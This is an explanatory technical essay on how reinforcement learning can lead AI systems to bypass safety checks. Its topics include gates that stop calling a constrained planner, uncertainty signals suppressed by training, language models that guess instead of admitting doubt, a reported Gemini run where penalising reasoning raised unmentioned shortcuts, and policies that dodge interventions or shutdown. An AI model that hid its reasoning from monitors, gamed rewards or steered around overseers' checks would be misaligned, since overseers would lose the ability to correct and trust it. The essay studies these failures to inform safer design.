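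Wang and colleagues describe rewarding answers only for format and correctness. If the collapsed run used the same rewards, thinking was not penalized, and the model stopped thinking because of how the algorithm distributes credit. In a robot with a constrained planner, a similar imbalance could lead the gate to stop calling the planner even if the planner's constraints never reduced the reward.

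Wang and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding the mode token separately. The rest of the answer still earned reward for being correct. Apart from a term that makes sure a mode token comes first, the mode token earned

E = w[(1 − a)H + a(1 − H)]

where H is the entropy of the choice between the two modes, from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when both are equally likely. The number a rises from near 0 to near 1 during training. Early on, the model earns more by keeping both modes in play, so it collects examples of each. Later it earns more by committing to one. The weight w depends mainly on how accurate the chosen mode was compared with the other on the same question, which steers the model towards the mode that works.

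The designers still chose the preferred mode by hand in some cases. When the two modes are about equally accurate, w favours answering directly, unless both do badly, in which case it favours thinking. Without these rules and a further correction, the model used the thinking mode far more often (on 83% of hard questions and 40% of easier ones) but was no more accurate.

The next table compares versions of the training on two benchmarks, one with fairly easy questions about charts and one with hard reasoning about text in images.

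| Reward for the mode token | Charts: thinking | Charts: accuracy | Hard reasoning: thinking | Hard reasoning: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 9.2% | 87.6% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| For certainty throughout | 0% | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% |
| For uncertainty throughout | 75.6% | 88.1% | 48.4% | 23.7% |
| For uncertainty first, then certainty | 24.3% | 89.1% | 61.9% | 26.5% |

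Rewarding certainty from the start caused the collapse again. Before reinforcement learning, the model already answered about 90% of these questions directly, and training strengthened that preference before the model had explored the alternative. On the hard questions, this version scored almost 8 points lower than the best one. On the charts, it was only 1.3 points behind and marginally better than before reinforcement learning, so a developer who tested it only on charts could easily miss that it had stopped thinking.

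In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify a second cause of the same collapse, which is that many methods give short answers a higher reward. Suppose a correct short answer earns 1.5 and a correct long one earns 1. In a group with three correct short answers and one correct long one, the average reward is 1.375, so the long answer has a negative advantage. Training then makes thinking less likely, even though it led to the right answer.

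The method first computes the advantage from correctness alone, then adds a small bonus for short correct answers, so a long correct answer is never penalised for its length. It also weakens the division by length and multiplies the weight of the mode token by ten. With the normal weight, the balance between the modes hardly changed during training because one token among thousands had too little influence.

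The resulting seven-billion-parameter model answered directly on 78% of questions in a standard mathematics benchmark, but on only 13% and 10% of questions from two harder competitions. Compared with a version that always reasoned before answering, it used 44% fewer tokens and was 3.6 percentage points more accurate on average.

Xu and colleagues also trained two earlier methods from the same starting point. AdaptThink, which uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm to encourage short reasoning, matched the average accuracy of always thinking with 40% fewer tokens. It answered directly on 78% of the standard questions and on 10% to 12% of the competition questions. Fang and colleagues' method, Thinkless, showed a similar pattern but lost half a point of accuracy. Neither method collapsed, so a reward for brevity doesn't always eliminate thinking, at least when wrong answers are common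 enough without it and count fully in the reward.

### Agents that can write a plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, let language models choose when to plan during a long task. Their main test was Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fends off monsters. At each step the model may write a new plan before acting or continue with the old one. The plans are ordinary text, and no separate search or world model checks them.

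A large model without extra training did best when it planned every four steps, scoring 0.379. It scored 0.343 when it never planned and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step also took more than three times as much text as planning every four steps. In a separate navigation task, the models that planned at every step doubled back most often. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that constant replanning makes an agent keep changing course.

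Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning. Early versions of the reward penalized invalid actions, overlong replies and planning too often. These penalties often led the agents to stop planning entirely, so the researchers removed them. Because the penalties were tested together, it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the one on planning.

A later experiment isolated the effect of penalising plans by deducting 0, 0.001 or 0.005 points for each token of a plan. The penalties made plans rarer and shorter, but the game score stayed about the same. Paglieri and colleagues think the trained agents had absorbed much of the planning into their ordinary behaviour, as in Labiosa and Hanna's joint training.

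A stable score would be much less reassuring if the planner enforced safety rules. It would show that the agent can do the task without the planner, but not that the agent still follows the rules, which would have to be measured separately. For example, a delivery robot could complete its deliveries without the planner after learning to cut across a school yard.

An agent also nearly stopped planning for a reason unrelated to any penalty on planning. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When Paglieri and colleagues set this penalty to half its best value, the agent wrote one plan at the start of the game and then hardly planned again. The starting model had learned from examples that mixed planning with direct action, and the weaker penalty allowed training to remove most of the planning.

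### A driving gate trained on its own

In the experiments on language models, training changed the gate and the rest of the model at the same time, so a falling rate of thinking could reflect a better direct mode, a different gate or both. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a driving simulator by training the gate with the rest of the system frozen.

The car's fast planner is a neural network that runs on every frame, ten times a second. The slow module, a language model with 13 billion parameters, provides guidance to the fast planner but doesn't drive the car itself. On each frame, the gate can request new guidance, reuse the last guidance or ignore it.

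Ang and colleagues first ran each training scene with eight fixed schedules, from a query on every frame to none at all, and taught the gate to imitate the best one. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r[t] = γΦ[t+1] − Φ[t] − λ·q[t]

where q[t] is 1 if the gate queries the slow module and 0 otherwise, λ is the fee for a query, and Φ is a running driving score between 0 and 1. Progress along the route counts at the end. The score Φ combines the time to a possible collision, speed limits and comfort, and multiplies the result by factors for collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. A serious collision that is the car's fault sets one of these factors to zero, which wipes out the whole score.

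At a fee of 0.001 per query, querying on all 150 frames of a scene would subtract 0.15. Ang and colleagues varied the fee and measured the result on difficult scenes, with the driving score now on a scale up to 100.

| Fee per query (λ) | Average frames between queries | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.91 | 67.25 |
| 0.0010 | 5.26 | 67.28 |
| 0.0015 | 5.69 | 66.90 |
| 0.0020 | 8.28 | 65.61 |

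Doubling the lowest penalty per query cut the number of queries by almost two thirds and left the score unchanged, so most of the queries made at the lowest penalty had been unnecessary. Doubling the penalty again lowered the score by 1.7 points, because the gate then skipped queries that would have improved the driving.

This is the clearest measurement here of a system losing something its designers wanted because its gate avoided calls, since only the gate could change. The reward counted collisions, but as in the inequality for when a gate calls the planner, including the harm doesn't guarantee a call if the fee is high enough. However, Ang and colleagues give only the total score for each fee, so the lost points may have come from slower or less comfortable driving rather than more danger.

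The slow module isn't a safety device either. On avoiding at-fault collisions, where higher is better, the system scored 85.1 when it queried the module on every frame, 86.0 with the fast planner alone, and 87.0 with the learned gate. Some of the gate's benefit came from ignoring bad guidance. Without that option, the overall driving score fell from 67.28 to 66.71 at almost the same query rate. Letting the system ignore the slow module would have been much harder to justify if the module had been a planner with reliable safety rules.

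### Gates that call too often

Some gates err in the other direction, as the driving experiments show for schedules set by hand. Querying the slow module on every frame scored 65.0, and querying it on every fifth frame scored 64.3 with the same average computing time as the learned gate. The best fixed schedule differed widely between types of scene. Querying on every frame worked best for following a long vehicle, while never querying worked best in scenes with high sideways acceleration. A single schedule for all scenes will therefore query too often in some and too rarely in others.

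Reinforcement learning doesn't always correct the problem. Paglieri and colleagues trained one agent without first showing it examples of when to plan. After training, it still wrote more than 20 times as much text as an agent that never planned, and it scored 0.210 to that agent's 0.274. It could have earned more by planning less, but it didn't learn to do so. The agent that had seen examples first scored 0.387 with less than a sixth of the text.

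The mode token can go wrong in the same way. When Xu and colleagues raised its weight above ten, training moved too fast, and the model used thinking on questions it could have answered directly. With Wang and colleagues' reward for constant uncertainty, the model used thinking on three quarters of the chart questions, where it hardly helped, and on fewer than half of the hard ones.

How often a gate calls the planner depends on more than the penalty on computation. The examples it starts from, the weight of its decision in training and the amount of exploration can matter as much, and they can make calls more or less frequent. Calling a constrained planner too often would usually waste time, while calling it too rarely could cause harm, but training on reward alone does not favor the safer mistake.

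### From computing time to constraints

No planner or slow module in these experiments had a safety constraint to enforce, so the results show how gates respond to a penalty on computation. How gates would respond to losing reward by obeying a constraint has to be worked out from the reward function. In Labiosa and Hanna's scheme, suppose the reactive policy reaches its goal in ten steps by crossing a forbidden square, and the shortest permitted route takes 14.

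| Planning cost (α) | Reactive policy | Planner without the constraint | Planner with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | −15 | −21 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −11 | −15.4 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −14 |

Reinforcement learning trains a gate only on total reward, so four points lost to a detour have the same effect as four points lost to computing time. A gate that learns to avoid one loss should therefore learn to avoid the other. The detour still loses four points when there is no penalty for computing time. This reasoning comes from arithmetic rather than experimental results.

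The effect might be weaker in practice. A constraint lowers the reward only where it blocks the best route, and Labiosa and Hanna's gate receives no map as input, so it couldn't identify those places. If one in ten situations that give the gate the same input contained the forbidden short cut, the average loss per call with free planning would be 0.4 points. Random variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small. If the gate did respond, it would have to skip the planner in all ten situations.

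A gate with more information could learn to skip a constrained planner only where the planner's rules reduce reward. The driving gate receives a summary of the scene, and a language model chooses its mode token after reading the whole question. If gates like these learned to skip the planner selectively, their overall call rate might barely change, which would make the avoidance harder to notice.

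Labiosa and Hanna's environments would be good for testing this. An experimenter could set α to zero, bar only the planner from certain squares, and neither reward nor penalize crossing them. The gate would need the map as input, and only the gate would be trained, as in the driving experiment. Lengthening the detour would then change only how much the constraint lowers the planner's return. If the gate called the planner less often as the detour grew, and mainly in tasks where a forbidden square lies on the shortest route, the constraint would be the likely cause.

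## How training can lower the uncertainty signal without lowering the risk

Even a gate with a fixed threshold, which learns nothing itself, calls the planner less often if further training lowers the uncertainty signal. Whether this is a problem depends on why the signal fell.

### Three reasons for a falling signal

The signal may fall because the reactive policy has become more competent and makes fewer mistakes. This probably explains why the four networks in Labiosa and Hanna's joint training came to agree as they learned to copy the planner. But greater competence lowers the risk only if the policy has become better at avoiding harm. A delivery robot that has practised the short cut across the school yard makes fewer steering errors there, so a signal that tracks steering errors should fall, but the robot may be just as likely to hit a child as before.

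Ordinary training may also lower the signal by making the policy overconfident or by making the members of an ensemble more alike. This can happen even when calling the planner does not reduce reward.

The reward lost to planner calls can feed back into the parameters that produce the uncertainty signal. Training then lowers the signal because the system earns more reward when it is low.

Signal suppression is a fall in the uncertainty signal without a matching fall in error or risk. Overconfidence and feedback both produce it.

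| Cause | Errors and risk | Happens even if planner calls lose no reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Fall with the signal | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Stay the same or rise | Yes |
| Feedback from lost reward | Stay the same or rise | No |

An engineer can't tell these causes apart by watching the signal or the number of planner calls, because both fall in every case. To detect suppression, the engineer has to measure how often the reactive policy fails at each level of the signal before and after training, counting violations of the planner's constraints as failures. To separate feedback from overconfidence, the engineer could train a second copy of the system in which calling the planner doesn't reduce reward. If the signal falls just as far in that copy, feedback is not the main cause.

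### A worked example with entropy

Suppose the robot has two options at a junction, the short cut and the road, and the reactive policy takes the short cut with probability p. As in Labiosa and Hanna's tasks with discrete moves, the uncertainty signal is an entropy,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The gate calls the planner when H is above 0.4.

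At first the policy chooses the shortcut 60% of the time. The entropy is 0.67, so the planner takes over and sends the robot by road. Training then rewards the shortcut, because it saves three minutes, until the policy chooses it 95% of the time. The entropy is now 0.20, so the planner no longer runs.

The next table shows this change, assuming that each yard crossing has a 2% chance of an accident and that the road has none.

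| Chance of choosing the short cut | Entropy (nats) | Does the planner run? | Accident risk per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | Yes | 0% |
| 75% | 0.56 | Yes | 0% |
| 90% | 0.33 | No | 1.8% |
| 95% | 0.20 | No | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.06 | No | 2.0% |

The system stops calling the planner when p passes about 86%, and the risk then jumps from zero to almost 2%. The entropy would be the same if the policy had learned to take the road 95% of the time, but losing the planner calls would then hardly matter. Entropy measures how concentrated the choice is, not which option the policy favors.

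Reward training tends to produce this kind of certainty even when one option is only slightly better. If the network computes p from a score z through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the short cut and the road. The slope is positive whenever r₁ is larger than r₂, so training keeps raising p towards 1. An advantage of three minutes gets there faster than an advantage of three seconds, but both end near certainty. After long training, low entropy may therefore show mostly that training has gone on for a long time.

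Many training methods counteract this by adding a bonus of βH to the reward, so that the policy keeps exploring. The best p is then 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/β)). With a reward difference of 0.5 and β = 0.5, the policy takes the short cut 73% of the time, the entropy is 0.58 and the planner runs. With β = 0.1, the policy takes the short cut over 99% of the time and the planner doesn't run. An engineer might choose β to make learning faster or more stable without realising that it also determines whether the safety constraints apply.

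If the gate is already active during training and hands the junction to the planner, the reactive policy doesn't act there, so it receives no reward for taking the short cut. Copying the planner would instead teach it to take the road. The policy could still become confident in the short cut if engineers train it before connecting it to a planner, as they often do. It may also learn to cut corners at other junctions, where the gate leaves it in charge, and generalise to this one.

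Ensembles have the same weakness, because their members can come to agree on a wrong answer. Suppose four networks propose steering angles of 10, 14, 18 and 22 degrees, and the correct angle is 10. The variance of the proposals is 20, and their average is wrong by 6 degrees. After more training on the same rewards, the networks propose 20, 21, 21 and 22 degrees. The variance is now only 0.5, but the average is wrong by 11 degrees. Networks that learn from the same experience tend to share its gaps, so if the reward never recorded accidents in the yard, all four can learn to cross it.

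### How lost reward reaches the signal

In the examples so far, the planner's effect on reward played no part in training. To see when it can, let θ stand for the weights of the reactive policy, and let u(θ) be an uncertainty signal computed from the same weights. The gate calls the planner with probability g(u), which rises with u. If the planner earns V_p and the reactive policy earns V_r, the expected reward is

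J = g(u)·V_p + (1 − g(u))·V_r

and its slope with respect to the weights is

dJ/dθ = g′(u)·(V_p − V_r)·du/dθ + (1 − g(u))·dV_r/dθ

The last term trains the reactive policy to get more reward, though not necessarily to act better. The other term feeds back into the uncertainty signal. When the planner gets less reward than the reactive policy, V_p − V_r is negative, and training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the signal.

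In the earlier example where the gate's reward leaves out accidents, the constrained planner earns 7.5 points and the reactive policy earns 10. Suppose the network has a separate output for its uncertainty, u, which can change while the network's driving stays the same, and the gate calls the planner with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(u − 0.4)/0.1)). At u = 0.67, the gate calls the planner 94% of the time and the system earns 7.66 points on average. At u = 0.20, the gate calls it 12% of the time and the system earns 9.70. Lowering u therefore raises the average reward by about two points without improving the network's driving.

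The same term can also help the designer. If the robot is lost and the planner earns 3.5 points more than the reactive policy, V_p − V_r is positive and training raises the signal. Feedback therefore makes the signal track how much reward a planner call gains or loses. This is useful if the reward includes the harm that the planner prevents, but otherwise it is dangerous.

Feedback through gradients requires a signal that depends on weights the training updates, and a training method that accounts for the signal's effect on the gate. With a hard threshold, a tiny change in the signal almost never changes the decision, so g′(u) is zero nearly everywhere and the feedback term vanishes. It returns if the gate is smooth or random, or if a single model writes the mode token and produces the action with the same weights. Engineers can also prevent this feedback by blocking the gradient or computing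 the signal with a separate, frozen network.

Selection can have the same effect even when the gradient is blocked. Developers usually save many versions of a network during training and keep the one with the highest return. Suppose two versions drive equally well, but by chance one has a higher uncertainty signal, so its gate calls the planner on 50 out of 100 decisions while the other's calls it on 5. With the rewards above, the first version earns 875 points and the second earns 987.5, so a developer choosing by return will keep the second. Training methods that make random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the return can also lower the signal, even if the gate uses a hard threshold.

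Selection can also act on thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 nats would stop the planner from ever running, because the entropy of a choice between two options never exceeds 0.69 nats. Selection can act on whole designs too, if a team compares several uncertainty signals and adopts the one with the best return. The evolutionary outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose would do this automatically. The effect of selection depends on the criterion. Miller and colleagues chose only among gates that had stayed safe in testing, so selection served as a safeguard.

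### Language models that stop admitting doubt

The closest measurements come from language models that can either answer a question or reply "I don't know". That reply is a bit like calling the planner, because the model gives up a chance of reward and avoids a possible mistake.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right had a higher expected score than a refusal.

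They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as problems missing a necessary number. On one set of 600 word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three test sets, ending below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Unanswerable questions are a good test for signal suppression because greater skill cannot explain why a model refuses fewer of them. It is harder to tell whether overconfidence or feedback explains the drop in refusals. Training never rewarded refusal, as in the feedback case, but the models also trained only on solvable problems and may have got into the habit of answering.

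Changing the training data reversed most of the damage. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although this training used only mathematics problems. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, with some larger drops on a set of only 40 competition questions. The smallest model's refusal rate barely rose until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

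Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the evidence is better in mathematics than elsewhere because all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. The results don't show whether a model that refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions would still answer factual questions that have answers. A gate whose uncertainty signal is always high would call the planner every time, which is safe but makes the gate useless.

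### Putting a price on "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) directly varied the reward for admitting doubt. Two small models, Granite and Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned a reward the researchers set between −0.5 and 0.3.

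If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. If "I don't know" earns *a*, a perfect reward-maximiser would answer only when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Granite says "I don't know" | Qwen says "I don't know" |
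|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

When "I don't know" earned a reward of −0.5, a blind guess among four options was just as good, and neither model ever said it didn't know. When it earned 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Granite had been right on only 47% of questions before training, so answering everything would have lost points. Qwen had been right on 67.5% and kept answering most questions.

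Qwen's "I don't know" replies were partly well placed, since it was right 82% of the time when it did answer. But its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48% of all questions while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, so almost half of the new "I don't know" replies seem to have replaced correct answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the overall trend is too large to be chance.

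These results are close to what the gate's inequality predicts. The models' medical knowledge probably changed little between reward settings, yet they expressed doubt anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. A gate that used this expressed doubt as its uncertainty signal would always or never call the planner, depending on a reward setting that the designer had chosen for other reasons.

Reward alone didn't always teach the model to say "I don't know". On mathematics problems that required a written answer, Granite almost never gave that response before training (0.03% of answers), so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce and the rate stayed effectively zero. A gate that has stopped calling its planner has the same problem. Jha and colleagues solved it by first training the model on examples where a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning,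 the model gave that answer on 39% of the problems, but it also solved fewer of them.

### Rewards that raise honest doubt

The most encouraging result is in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, where Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Qwen3-8B to make fewer factual errors. The reward worked as follows:

1. The model answered a request taken from real conversations with chatbots.
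2. A search program retrieved passages on the topic from stored web pages.
3. A second language model compared the whole answer with those passages.
4. The answer earned 1 point if the second model found no contradiction, and 0 if it found any.

The training rewards "I don't know" as much as a correct answer because it contradicts nothing. After training, the model expressed doubt on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a harder multiple-choice test. It had rarely done so before training. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA.

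Chen and colleagues also made the model give its best guess on every question. Its accuracy was practically unchanged, at 20.6% on PopQA compared with 20.2% before training. Reinforcement learning had therefore left the model's ability to answer about the same but made it much better at indicating when it didn't have the answer, which is the opposite of signal suppression.

A model could earn the maximum reward by always replying "I don't know". Chen and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which made it easier to keep correct answers than to abandon them. When the penalty was too weak, the model avoided errors by writing very short, uninformative responses. Keeping the model's uncertainty signal informative therefore depended on the strength of the penalty as well as the reward.

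*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* describes a closer parallel to an ensemble. An and Xu (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and mark each answer "sure" or "unsure". They grouped the answers by meaning and gave a confidence reward to a "sure" answer if at least five of the ten had the same meaning, and to an "unsure" answer if fewer than five did.

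The confidence reward was meant to make the model's stated confidence match its consistency. But a model could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer ten times and marking it "sure" each time. An and Xu foresaw this and added a separate reward for correct answers. Without a similar check, a robot rewarded for agreement among its networks could learn to make them agree on a forbidden route.

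The method scored higher than every alternative tested on three unfamiliar sets of questions. The score combines answering known questions with admitting doubt about unknown ones. On the training dataset, however, a simpler method of learning from labelled examples scored higher, mainly because it was better at admitting doubt.

These experiments all measure uncertainty that a model expresses in words. "I don't know" is the model's final output, whereas a robot's gate takes a number as input and then hands control to a separate planner. The models also had no safety constraints to avoid. But the experiments do show that reward training can greatly raise or lower expressed uncertainty while the underlying knowledge stays roughly the same, and a numerical signal produced by trained weights could plausibly change in the same way.

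### How often current models guess

Commercial models differ greatly in how often they express uncertainty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a "hallucination rate", which is a model's wrong answers as a percentage of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The rest are questions where the model expresses uncertainty instead of answering. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% therefore gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions.

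| Model | Figure published in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The figures for a single model also vary. Engadget's October launch report, *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, gives rates of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon and 54% for GPT-6 Astra. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but this variation is far too small to explain the gap between 4% and 59%.

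All these models come from companies that use reinforcement learning heavily, so heavy use of it does not inevitably lead to frequent guessing. OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. The figures can't show which training choices made the difference, because companies change many things between models.

Selecting models by an overall knowledge score could favour guessing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on an overall measure of factual knowledge, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points. A developer who compared the two on that score alone would have preferred the newer model, even though it guessed more.

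### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Google has reported an accident that closely resembles feedback into a safety signal. Developers often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. This can reveal, for example, that the model is about to take a shortcut (complete a task in a way its designers didn't intend). Monitoring works only if the written reasoning includes what the model is going to do.

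In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have greatly overstated how much the problem had shrunk.

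Written reasoning plays a similar role here to a robot's uncertainty signal. The trained weights produce it, a safety mechanism depends on it, and the penalty lowered the reward for some honest reasoning. The model could increase its reward by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of those it took, and training evidently led to at least some underreporting.

The comparison has limits. The penalty acted directly on the text, whereas lost reward from planner calls would affect an uncertainty signal only through the gate's decisions, which is a weaker and noisier route. Written reasoning is also much richer than a single number, so a model has more ways to leave something out. The incident supports the general claim that training can separate a safety signal from the behaviour it is supposed to reveal, but it involved no planner or measure of uncertainty, so it can't show how quickly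 this would happen to a gate.

Google's usual policy is to keep such penalties away from the reasoning. Its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, states that the company avoids "training directly against our monitors" or using their outputs as a training signal. Such a policy works only if the training code implements it correctly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, at least the company's second, which affected about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. An engineer who intends to keep the planner's effect on reward away from the uncertainty signal would need to test that the training code does so.

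## Avoiding the planner through the choice of states and the shape of the policy

A robot can also learn to use its planner less even if the gate and the rule behind the uncertainty signal don't change. The reactive policy controls where the robot goes, so training can teach it routes on which the gate never calls the planner. Training can also teach it to act in ways that don't trigger the gate. Whether either happens depends heavily on the learning algorithm, and some well-known algorithms ignore takeovers by the planner.

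### When the executed action is not the policy's own

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the system carries out whatever action its policy picks. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, keeps the usual states, actions and rewards and adds a function

P_A(a | π, s)

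This is the probability that the system executes action a in state s when its policy is π. If nothing interferes, it equals π(a | s).

A planner takeover fits this model. Suppose the gate calls the planner with probability g(π, s), and the planner then picks action a with probability ρ(a | s). The probability of executing a is

P_A(a | π, s) = (1 − g(π, s))·π(a | s) + g(π, s)·ρ(a | s)

The function can depend on the whole policy, not only on the action the policy picks in s, so it also covers gates that use the disagreement among the policy's own networks.

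The reward in this model depends only on the state and the executed action, so a takeover lowers it only when the planner picks a less rewarding action. The model therefore captures the reward lost to the planner's constraints, whereas the experiments on learned gates measured the computation that planning uses.

### Changing the route or changing the proposal

Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that a learning algorithm can have when takeovers lower the reward. One, the adversarial state incentive, favours policies that steer towards situations where takeovers are rarer or less restrictive.

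Suppose the school yard has two entrances. At the north entrance, the reactive policy's networks usually disagree, so the gate calls the planner on 90% of visits, and the planner sends the robot round by road. At the south entrance, the networks agree and the robot crosses the yard. The short cut takes six minutes through the north entrance and seven through the south, while the road takes nine. If the robot learns to use the south entrance because the planner doesn't take over there, this is trigger-state avoidance, which means choosing a course of action because it keeps the system out of situations in which the planner would take over.

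An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that prevent the planner from taking over in the situation the robot is already in. The robot still goes to the north entrance, but its networks now agree there, so the gate does not call the planner. The same can happen with a simpler gate that calls the planner whenever the policy proposes a turn sharper than 20 degrees. A policy that makes two turns of 19 degrees gets into the yard unchecked. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter that screened its actions.

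Avoiding takeovers is often harmless. For example, if the planner takes over on an icy bridge, the designer loses nothing when the robot learns to use a bridge without ice. The south entrance is different because it leads across the same yard without the check. The number of takeovers falls in both cases, so to tell them apart an engineer would have to find out whether the new route satisfies the planner's constraints.

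In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too quickly near the ground. An algorithm that learned only to avoid these stops kept the lander away from the ground, so it never landed. Training penalised the stops themselves and gave no reward for landing, which created a much stronger incentive to avoid them than there is in Langlois and Everitt's model.

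### Why the learning rule matters

Many algorithms learn values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. After each step, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a is the action that the system actually executed. If the planner sent the robot down the road, Q-learning updates its estimate for the road, just as if the policy had picked it. The maximum then assumes that the robot can take the best action in the next state, whether or not the planner would take over there. Takeovers affect which actions the robot experiences, but they don't enter the values. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for the same environment without takeovers.

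The Sarsa algorithm replaces the maximum with the value of one next action, Q(s′, a′). Takeovers make a′ ambiguous, because the policy may pick one action while the planner executes another.

Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy picks, so it estimates how well the policy would do if nothing overrode it. Improving the policy against that estimate gives the same result as Q-learning.

Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that the system executes. Its value for arriving at the north entrance includes the planner's detour, so the robot learns to stay away. But when Empirical Sarsa chooses an action, it takes the one with the highest value, as if the system were certain to execute it. It accounts for takeovers in later steps but ignores one in the current step, so it has the adversarial state incentive but not the adversarial policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt also show that its equations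 sometimes have no solution, in which case training is not guaranteed to converge.

Evolution strategies try random changes to the whole policy and favour those that raise the total reward, without estimating the value of single actions. If a takeover lowers the total reward, any way of avoiding it raises the total, so this kind of direct reward maximisation creates both incentives.

In the yard example, with computing time left out, these rules would produce three different robots.

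| Learning rule | What the robot learns to do | Average return | Deliveries that cross the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | Go to the north entrance and try to cross | −8.7 | 10% |
| Empirical Sarsa | Go to the south entrance and cross | −7 | 100% |
| Direct reward maximisation | Cross at the north entrance with networks that agree | −6 | 100% |

The safest robot gets the lowest return because it ignores how the overrides work. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that ignoring this is generally suboptimal.

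The more reliably the planner takes over, the less an engineer can count on Q-learning to ignore it. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa assume that the system keeps executing every action in every state. If the planner took over on every visit to the north entrance, the robot would never learn the value of crossing from there. A Q-learning robot with a low initial estimate for crossing would then know only the road, value the entrance at −9 and head south, exactly like Empirical Sarsa. A neural network might estimate the value of crossing there by generalising from crossings elsewhere, but the proofs don't guarantee this.

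### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved the first results of this kind in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They considered robots that people have to stop during learning. In their example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The shutdowns make going outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its owners want the boxes.

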